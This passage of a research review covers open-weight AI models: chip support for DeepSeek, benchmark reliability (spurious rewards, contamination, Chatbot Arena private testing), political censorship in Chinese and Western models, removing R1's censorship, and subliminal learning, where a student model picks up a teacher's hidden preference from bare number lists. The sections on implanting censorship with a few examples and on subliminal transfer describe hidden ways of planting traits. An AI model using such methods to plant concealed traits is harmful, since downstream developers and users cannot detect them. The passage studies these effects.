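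DeepSeek introduced V4.1 in September 2026, about 20 weeks after V4, so the month that the MI355X spent far below its potential was roughly a fifth of V4's time as the newest design. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) describes further changes to the attention mechanism, including a cache that keeps recent text in 8 bits and a compressed record of older text in 4 bits. Each such change requires new kernels, so the disadvantage recurs, and users can avoid it by staying with Nvidia.

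### Ascend and Nvidia compared

SemiAnalysis had no direct comparison of Huawei and Nvidia chips on V4 in June 2026. DeepSeek later published its own charts for the Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B200, with both chips running the same model with the same settings. The figures in 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* are approximate because a contributor read them off these charts.

| Simultaneous requests per chip | Ascend 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend as a share of B200 |
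|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

By its specifications, the B200 does 5.6 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as the Ascend chip and reads its memory about twice as fast. With few requests, these advantages make little difference, probably because both chips spend a large part of each step on fixed delays such as communication. The B200 performs much better when handling many requests at once, as busy services do to keep costs down. It also reads users' input faster, with the Ascend chip reaching about 37% of its speed.

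DeepSeek's live service produces about 138 tokens per second per user on Ascend chips. The contributor compared this speed with the charts and estimated that each chip was handling around 64 requests. DeepSeek has not confirmed this estimate, but if it is right, the Ascend chip was doing a little under half as much work as a B200 would.

Some of the live figures are better than most users would get. The typical response began after 277 milliseconds, with an average input of about 98,000 tokens. But 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the input was already in the cache from earlier requests, so the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens on average. Responses would take longer to begin for a company whose users keep sending new documents.

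DeepSeek also estimated that each Ascend card brings in 117.9 yuan of revenue per hour at off-peak prices, compared with 318.1 yuan for an unnamed competitor's card, according to *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026). The reporter takes the competitor's card to be a B200 or the related GB200. The Ascend card's revenue is again 37% of the competitor's, so it would have to cost no more than 37% as much per hour, including electricity, to give the same return. Many Chinese companies can't choose freely between the two, because US export controls restrict which Nvidia chips they can buy.

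### Which way the dependence runs

If open models draw users towards particular chips, DeepSeek's users should be moving to Huawei. There is some sign of this in China. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. It cites DeepSeek V4 as one cause and export controls as another, but export controls would have increased Huawei's sales even without DeepSeek.

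Outside China, a company that already owns Nvidia chips has little reason to replace them to run V4. The model worked on those chips from the start, and DeepSeek has kept publishing code for them.

It is easier to see how chips affect the choice of model. An AMD owner who wanted DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 had to wait for a usable version or choose another model. An Ascend owner has good reason to choose DeepSeek, because its models come with tested code for that chip. Chips influence developers too. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests that scarce chips in China encouraged many of the efficiency improvements in Chinese open models.

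Chips therefore constrain the choice of model more than the reverse. Chipmakers also gain most of the leverage. Nvidia can charge more because new models usually work on its chips first, while DeepSeek can't charge an Ascend owner for code it has already released under a permissive licence. DeepSeek does gain some influence over Huawei, which benefits from testing and promoting its chips with a leading model. AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia* calls V4 a "reference workload" for China's chips and software, but cautions that this does not show CANN has caught up with CUDA.

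Inference engines are another source of dependence. The teams behind vLLM and SGLang have founded companies, Inferact and RadixArk, and each has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Shan and colleagues. These companies could prioritize paying customers' chips or models. But both engines are strong and open source, so users could switch to the other one or fork the code.

Portable programming languages could reduce the chipmakers' advantage. Triton, which OpenAI developed, lets programmers write kernels for Nvidia and AMD chips in a language similar to Python. PyTorch, the foundation-run software used to build most models, can generate Triton code automatically. DeepSeek promotes TileLang for the same purpose and says it is simpler than CUDA.

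AMD's work on V4 shows both the value and the limits of these languages. Its engineers first replaced the general-purpose attention code with a much faster TileLang version, then later rewrote it in Triton for a further gain. For several other operations, they used AMD's own kernels.

DeepSeek likewise had to release separate Ascend versions of its libraries for matrix multiplication and communication. It also left a piece of hand-tuned code out of the public attention kernel. According to 钛媒体, the omission made the kernel 5–10% slower and the whole system at most 5% slower. That is a small loss for most users, but a company with thousands of chips would notice it.

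Portable languages are therefore more likely to shorten the wait before a new model runs on a chip than to make all chips run it equally well. AI coding tools may shorten the wait further. Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies told Reuters that these tools were already cutting the time needed to optimize software for new hardware from months to weeks. Faster adaptation would help AMD and Huawei most, because Nvidia's customers seldom have to wait.

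## Benchmarks and the default research model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, such as 500 maths problems with known answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to judge whether a new training method works. When one model family is dominant, other developers may copy its developer's choice of benchmarks, which then become the standard for judging models. Researchers may also test new methods on that family by default, and might then mistake a method that works only on that family for a general improvement.

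### Which models researchers use

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Some names, such as Llama and Gemini, have other meanings, and many papers mention a model without using it. Dunivin trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to remove both kinds of false match. Another classifier removed statements that authors had used AI to help write the paper. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had studied a model or used one as a research tool.

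Researchers who use several model families in a paper are often comparing them, while those who use only one have usually chosen it to do a particular task. The table shows the share of papers using each family in the first half of 2026.

| Family | Papers using one family (16,125) | Papers using several (29,000) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
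| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

In papers that used only one model family, Qwen made up 49.9% of the open-weight selections, and Chinese models, including Qwen, made up 60.5%. OpenAI's closed models were still the most common choice overall, so Qwen is the default only among open models. It became the default recently. In 2024, Llama appeared in 58.7% of the papers that used several families, but researchers have since moved away from it, as adapter developers did.

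Much of Qwen's lead comes from China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Other open models were slightly less popular at Chinese institutions than elsewhere, which suggests that openness was not the attraction. These estimates are rough, because Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone.

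### Training with meaningless rewards

Qwen's position matters most in research on reinforcement learning, where it became the usual test model. In the common version for maths, a model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began with a score of 49.4% on the benchmark MATH-500, and got these results:

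| Which answers earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random, with a 50% chance each | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones.

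The researchers then repeated the experiment on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards, including rewards for wrong answers. Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse when rewards were random or given for wrong answers. OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, made large gains only when rewarded for correct answers.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before the extra training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with meaningless rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Simply making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4%, while the same sentence cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from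 36.8% to 15.2%. The extra training apparently made Qwen more likely to use an ability it already had.

Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods. One trained a model on its own most common answers to the test questions, and the other used a single worked problem. On Qwen, both matched training with correct answers, but they often produced no gain on other model families. Shao and colleagues cite ten papers that based their conclusions mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some of those conclusions may hold for other models, but tests on Qwen alone cannot show that.

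Part of the gain may come from an unfairly low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the score a model gets from better prompting, which requires no training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a commentary on the experiment, subtracts about 15 points to correct for the low start, leaving a gain of about 5 points from random rewards and about 15 from correct ones. The correction is approximate, but it removes most of the gain from random rewards.

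### Whether Qwen had seen the test

Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test questions and their answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by showing models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. The table gives the share of problems each model completed word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
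|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. It could complete problems from the older tests but none from the two tests published after its release, the pattern contamination would produce.

Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, while random ones gave small, unstable gains or none. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the earlier results. The results in *Spurious Rewards* fit this explanation. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 none of the alternatives to correct rewards added more than 4.5 points.

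Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied where a Qwen model retrieves memorised answers. They copied the internal signals of a version trained with meaningless rewards into the original model, one layer at a time, and found that retrieval happens mainly in layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the scores that came from contamination by strengthening or weakening certain units in those layers. They found signs of the same memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2.

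The study had two co-authors from Alibaba, Qwen's developer. A researcher at Alibaba's DAMO Academy also co-wrote *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which disputes that contamination is the full explanation. It reports that random rewards raised a Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. DeepSeek had trained this model to imitate R1, and Chen and colleagues say that both R1 and the original Llama showed contamination on the same test. The result shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen, but it does not rule out memorised answers.

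Researchers also disagree about how random rewards could improve a model. The training method limits how much one update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% of its old value. A token's probability can therefore rise from 50% only to 60%, but from 85% to 100%. Shao and colleagues think this asymmetry strengthens a model's existing tendencies. But when Chen and colleagues removed the limit, Qwen often improved more. They suggest instead that stronger models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

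The best evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares two versions of OLMo 2, one saved at the end of its main pre-training and the other shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun adding carefully chosen material. The researchers trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards, then tested them on newly generated maths problems. When the later version had written the training answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9.

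Luck played a large part, since the later version improved from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run with answers written by the earlier one, but gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs. Even so, memorised answers cannot easily explain large gains on new problems. Contamination probably accounts for much of Qwen's improvement on the older tests, but random rewards can also bring out skills that a model has and rarely uses.

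The original researchers have since become more cautious too. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they write that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The version of *Spurious Rewards* accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, recommends testing new methods on several model families and using random rewards as a control. If a method does no better than random rewards, researchers have little reason to credit its design for any gains.

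Following this advice takes computing time and some adjustment of settings for each new method. Staying with Qwen requires less of both and lets researchers compare their results directly with earlier papers. Alibaba benefits because outsiders develop and publish methods that work on its models, but it gains little leverage over these researchers because they don't need a newer version to repeat an old experiment.

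### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the contests between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began the study after one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in too few contests.

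"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, found that developers could test several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the three months before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period. No academic laboratory tested any. Each score is partly luck, so the highest of several is likely to be too high. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, one scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

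Arena disputed several of the findings:

| Issue | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private testing | About 100 points from 10 versions, in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive |
| Who could test privately | A few preferred developers | Any developer, under a policy public since March 2024 |
| Open models' share of the data | 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones | 40.9% for all open models |
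| Value of training on Arena data | Win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it says little about Arena itself |

Arena's argument about the size of the gain is stronger. The simulated figure depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and elsewhere in the same paper they give a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. A lead of 11 points means winning only about 51.6% of contests, though that could still change the ranking of closely matched models.

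The two sides barely disagree about the open models' share, since 29.7% and 8.9% add up to 38.6%. Arena objected to a figure that left out open-weight models such as Llama. The data was still divided very unequally. Google received an estimated 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared their 29.7%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. This also gives those models' developers more prompts and votes to learn from.

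Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, although its official list of retired models had only 47. Of those 205 models, 64% were open.

LMArena (2025) changed its policy in May so that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, the released model's score is provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. The site also promised to publish a list of retired models and release all votes behind the leaderboard. It did not adopt two of the researchers' main proposals, which were to publish the score of every version tested and to limit developers to about three private versions at a time.

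Private testing on Arena favoured large developers, whether or not they published their weights. Meta, which used it most, released Llama 4 with open weights. The high Arena scores did not keep users with Llama, whose share on OpenRouter collapsed after the launch. Arena has more lasting influence because it decides which models appear, how often users see them and when to retire them.

### Who writes the tests

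Most published benchmarks come from universities, alone or with companies. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, classified 230 papers as academic, 186 as joint work between universities and industry, and 33 as industry alone. These counts don't separate developers of open models from closed laboratories, and they weight little-used and famous tests equally.

The history of individual tests suggests that closed laboratories have influenced benchmarks more than Alibaba has. Researchers mainly at Berkeley compiled the MATH problems in 2021, and OpenAI researchers later selected the 500 that became MATH-500. A team led from Princeton created SWE-bench, which tests how well models fix software, and OpenAI helped produce its widely used "Verified" version. Alibaba did not write MATH-500, though the popularity of its Qwen models may have made the test more common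 in research.

Developers of open and closed models also use many of the same benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected benchmarks cited in at least two release reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese developers of open models, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. This overlap shows that the companies compete on the same benchmarks, but not which company chose a benchmark first.

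A benchmark can also spread for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks and found that researchers more often used those with prominent authors and code that ran. Other measures of code quality made no clear difference. A well-known laboratory would therefore have an advantage, whether or not its models are freely modifiable.

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118 claimed to cover any of the difficulties of working in an organisation, such as getting approval or finding information that a colleague holds. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which sells expert-made tests and training data to AI developers, so they have an interest in demand for new tests. If the finding is right, developers of every kind have been improving models mainly for isolated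 tasks.

No study reviewed here shows that developers of open models have more influence over which benchmarks become standard than closed laboratories, universities or independent evaluators do. They have clearer influence over which of their own scores are published. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers tend to report tests that show their models' strengths, and that scores listed under the same benchmark name may come from different testing software. Anyone with a copy of an open model can run the tests its developer left out, and a company choosing a model can add questions from its own work that no developer has seen.

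## Values and censorship that survive modification

A language model's values are the consistent choices in its answers, such as which requests it refuses, which facts it includes and which opinions it favours. The original developer makes most of these choices, deliberately or not, before anyone else downloads the weights. A developer who adapts the model can change some of them, but only the ones they notice.

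Refusals are easier to notice than slanted or incomplete answers, which look like any other answer. General tendencies, such as leaning left or favouring military force in a crisis, appear only across many answers. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) call refusals and stock denials "hard censorship" and the omission or playing down of important facts "soft censorship". They found that models seldom combined the two, so a test that counts only refusals can miss a heavily censored model.

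### Where a model's values come from

Some values come from the pre-training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for material that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found it in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the material in the training data.

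To measure how state-scripted news affects a model, researchers trained Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese text, on more of it. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news about similar events had a weaker effect. The researchers gave each version standard English-language post-training before testing it, and this did not remove the slant.

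Post-training also adds values. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used questions from a US election survey to compare Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B before and after post-training. Before post-training, the models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. Afterwards, their answers were as consistent as those of strong partisans. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 and OLMo with a different method and found that post-training had a moderate or small effect on most questions. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the test.

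The law can also dictate a model's values. China's rules, in force since August 2023, require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before launching a service that could influence public opinion (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). They must also prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models.

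Finally, a developer can add filters to its website or app. DeepSeek's app monitors questions and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a response, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). These filters are not part of the weights, so they do not affect people who run the model themselves. The table shows what a later user can do about each source.

| Source | Typical effect | What a later user can do |
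|---|---|---|
| Filters on the developer's service | Blocked or deleted answers | Run the weights elsewhere |
| Post-training | Refusals, stock answers, political leanings | Train the model on different answers |
| Pre-training data | Missing facts and favourable wording, sometimes in only one language | Supply reliable documents with each question, or train on more text |

Legal requirements have no row because they work through the other three.

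### Political content in Chinese open models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations for most of them. The questions covered protests, dissidents, ethnic minorities, Taiwan and other subjects. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the main facts, for example if it did not say that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. These are the results for questions in Chinese:

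| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| Five versions of Llama and GPT | 0–2.8% | 6–10% (GPT only) |

Refusals and inaccuracy did not always go together. BaiChuan refused most often but was no less accurate than the GPT models by this measure. Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, and others left out the important part. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

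The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the country of origin made a much bigger difference than the language. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove the law was the cause. They also queried the models through programming interfaces, so filters on hosted services may account for some of the refusals.

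Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied DeepSeek R1 more closely. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases, and openly refused in 2.7%.

When the researchers translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese but only 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The English rate is 100% by design, so these figures measure how much of the censorship carries over to other languages, not how often R1 censors ordinary questions.

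Other Chinese models censored far fewer of the same questions. DeepSeek-V3, running on Microsoft's cloud, censored 13.4%. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030, although its official website was much stricter. R1 showed no censorship when it summarised or translated articles on sensitive subjects, so a company that uses it to process its own documents may never encounter this censorship.

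The US government has run its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. That ratio does not show how common such answers were. The announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so the agency was not neutral.

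*CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) reports tests of Moonshot's model in four languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and the rates in Spanish and Arabic were very low. The Chinese-language result was similar to that of R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1 and the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so scores from the two reports are not comparable.

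CAISI's later reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from May and July 2026, measure capabilities, and the GLM report also covers security and safeguards, but neither includes scores for political content. CAISI's figures for 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to the models people now download.

A later academic paper, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), tested ten models with requests that differed only in their political details. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned another country or an invented one. They were also more likely to refuse requests that could mobilise people, even for peaceful activities in support of the government. This resembles China's censorship of social media, which also targets collective action.

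Slanted answers are harder to count than refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found few outright refusals from DeepSeek, but considerable suppression within its answers. On sensitive subjects, the final answer often differed from the preceding reasoning. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes an Estonian study in which DeepSeek gave a vague answer to a question about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, then added that China had always supported peace and dialogue.

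### US and European models

American and European models also reflect political choices, and some repeat restrictions from other countries. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, tested ten models from five American companies and DeepSeek. According to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism relating to five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where those laws do not apply.

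Osmonbekov reports that Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick wrote every protest flyer testers requested about Donald Trump and King Charles. It refused all 15 requests about Xi Jinping and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, five for each. Not every developer made this choice, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no political requests about any country.

American models also give different answers in different languages. Waight and colleagues asked the same political questions in Chinese and English, and Osmonbekov reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. A user in Taiwan or Singapore who avoids Chinese models to escape Beijing's influence could still encounter some of it through an American model's training data.

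On domestic politics, the models tend to lean left. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that versions tested before post-training were close to neutral, that post-training moved them left, and that no model was clearly on the right.

There is less evidence about European models. Noels and colleagues included the French company Mistral among the 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models they questioned about political figures in six languages. They found some censorship everywhere, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* excludes Mistral Nemo because the answers of its version before post-training depended entirely on the order of the options.

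A model's country of origin does not reliably predict some of its general tendencies. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crises to resolve. DeepSeek tended to favour escalation, as did Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen2 and a small Llama model. GPT-4o was less hawkish. A company that replaced DeepSeek with Llama for political reasons might unknowingly get a model with the same tendency.

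### Retraining DeepSeek R1

The best-known attempt to remove a model's censorship is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity identified about 300 topics that R1 censored, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained R1 to answer them. Perplexity reports in *R1 1776* that it tested the modified model on more than 1,000 questions, using human reviewers and AI judges, and that the model kept its reasoning ability.

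Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1 1776 on their 10,030 questions and found no refusals or stock answers. Two AI judges then compared 600 of its answers for accuracy with answers the researchers had obtained from the original R1 by getting around its censorship. One judge preferred the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and the other 62.5%. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08.

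Both judges were OpenAI models, and they may have made mistakes about obscure events. But the result suggests that the original R1 already contained many of the facts it left out of its answers. Retraining made the model answer, and may also have trained it to connect people with famous protests whether or not they took part.

Perplexity also retrained a smaller model, the version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find topics the retrained model would not discuss. It answered questions on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party at full precision, but refused many of them when compressed to 8-bit weights, which was the version Perplexity's API was running.

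A likely explanation is that the retraining changed many weights only slightly, and rounding them to 8 bits cancelled some of the changes. Perplexity's fixed set of test questions had not revealed the problem. A developer who modifies a model to remove a behaviour therefore has to test every compressed version they ship.

Further training could also undo such a change. None of these tests involved training R1 1776 further on ordinary material, so they don't show whether its censorship would return if, for example, a bank fine-tuned it on financial reports.

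Fine-tuning on unrelated material can change political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes training two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on preferences for different sports teams, then asking them to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 9. The original model almost always gave gay marriage a 9, while both copies occasionally gave it a 1. The copies did not move consistently left or right.

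*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a political quiz, but it made no difference whether the training material was political. An adapter developer can therefore shift a model's leanings by accident, and may struggle to shift them in a chosen direction. Some of the shift may come from how leanings are tested, since the quiz scores also changed with the wording of the prompts.

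People who can retrain a model can also change its safety training, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that people who host an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

### What a model inherits from its teacher

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train six smaller Qwen and Llama models. When Naseh and colleagues gave these models the questions that R1 had censored, the models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of them, mostly questions about Tiananmen Square. Little of R1's censorship carried over, probably because few of the examples dealt with sensitive subjects.

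Rager and colleagues examined the largest of the six, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and did find a pattern of political refusals. Naseh's questions came mostly from Reddit and Twitter, whereas Rager's program searched for topics the model would refuse and then had the model write requests about them. A model can answer nearly all ordinary questions on a subject and still refuse certain requests about it.

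A few censored examples in the training data are enough to pass censorship on to a model. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some censored answers about Taiwan. With ten censored answers, the model censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5% and also began to censor other sensitive topics. Its maths and science scores barely fell, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change.

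An adapter developer can try to guard against this by removing political material before training, but experiments on subliminal learning show that the remaining text sometimes still carries traces of the teacher's views.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning occurs when a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

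1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, which left 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on those numbers.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts and collecting 100 answers to each.

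Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% when both training and testing used Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). The figure reached 97.9% when both used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

The effect usually weakened sharply or vanished when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. For example, the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. The effect also varied with the size of the LoRA adapter, disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, and never appeared in Llama 3.1.

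A shared base model matters because of how the weights change. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and that learning to love wolves moves the teacher a distance *ε* in the direction *Δ*, where *Δ* has length 1. Training on the teacher's numbers then moves the student by *δ*. Following the reasoning in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the square of the distance between the two models changes by

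|*δ*|² − 2*ε*(*δ* · *Δ*).

The product *δ* · *Δ* is positive if the student has moved at least partly in the teacher's direction. If the step is also small enough, the whole expression is negative and the student ends up closer to the teacher.

In a simplified example, the teacher and student each have only two weights, and both models start at (0, 0). Training the teacher to prefer wolves moves it to (1, 0), and training the student on the teacher's number lists moves it to (0.2, 0.3). The squared distance between them falls from 1 to 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73. The student has picked up a little of the change that makes the teacher prefer wolves, although it has seen only numbers. In a model with different starting weights, the first weight would have a different function, and the same movement would probably have nothing to do with wolves.

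*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how much the shared starting point matters. It used Pythia models with 160 million parameters, which researchers have trained repeatedly with different random starting weights and the training text in different orders. A run counted as successful if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did.

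| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| They were the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither size: one had 160 million parameters, the other 410 million | 18% | 1.9 |
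| Neither design: one was a Pythia model, the other an OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually very small. Belonging to the same family isn't enough, since two sizes of Pythia passed on hardly anything. The risk is greatest when a developer trains a model on the output of someone else's fine-tune of that same model.

Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights, which contradicts Nief and colleagues. Tang and colleagues used much smaller models, and the disagreement is unresolved. They partly explain how numbers can carry a preference even though a person checking the data for suspicious content would find nothing to remove. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number appeared, 40–92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models and 5–36% in the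 OLMo models.

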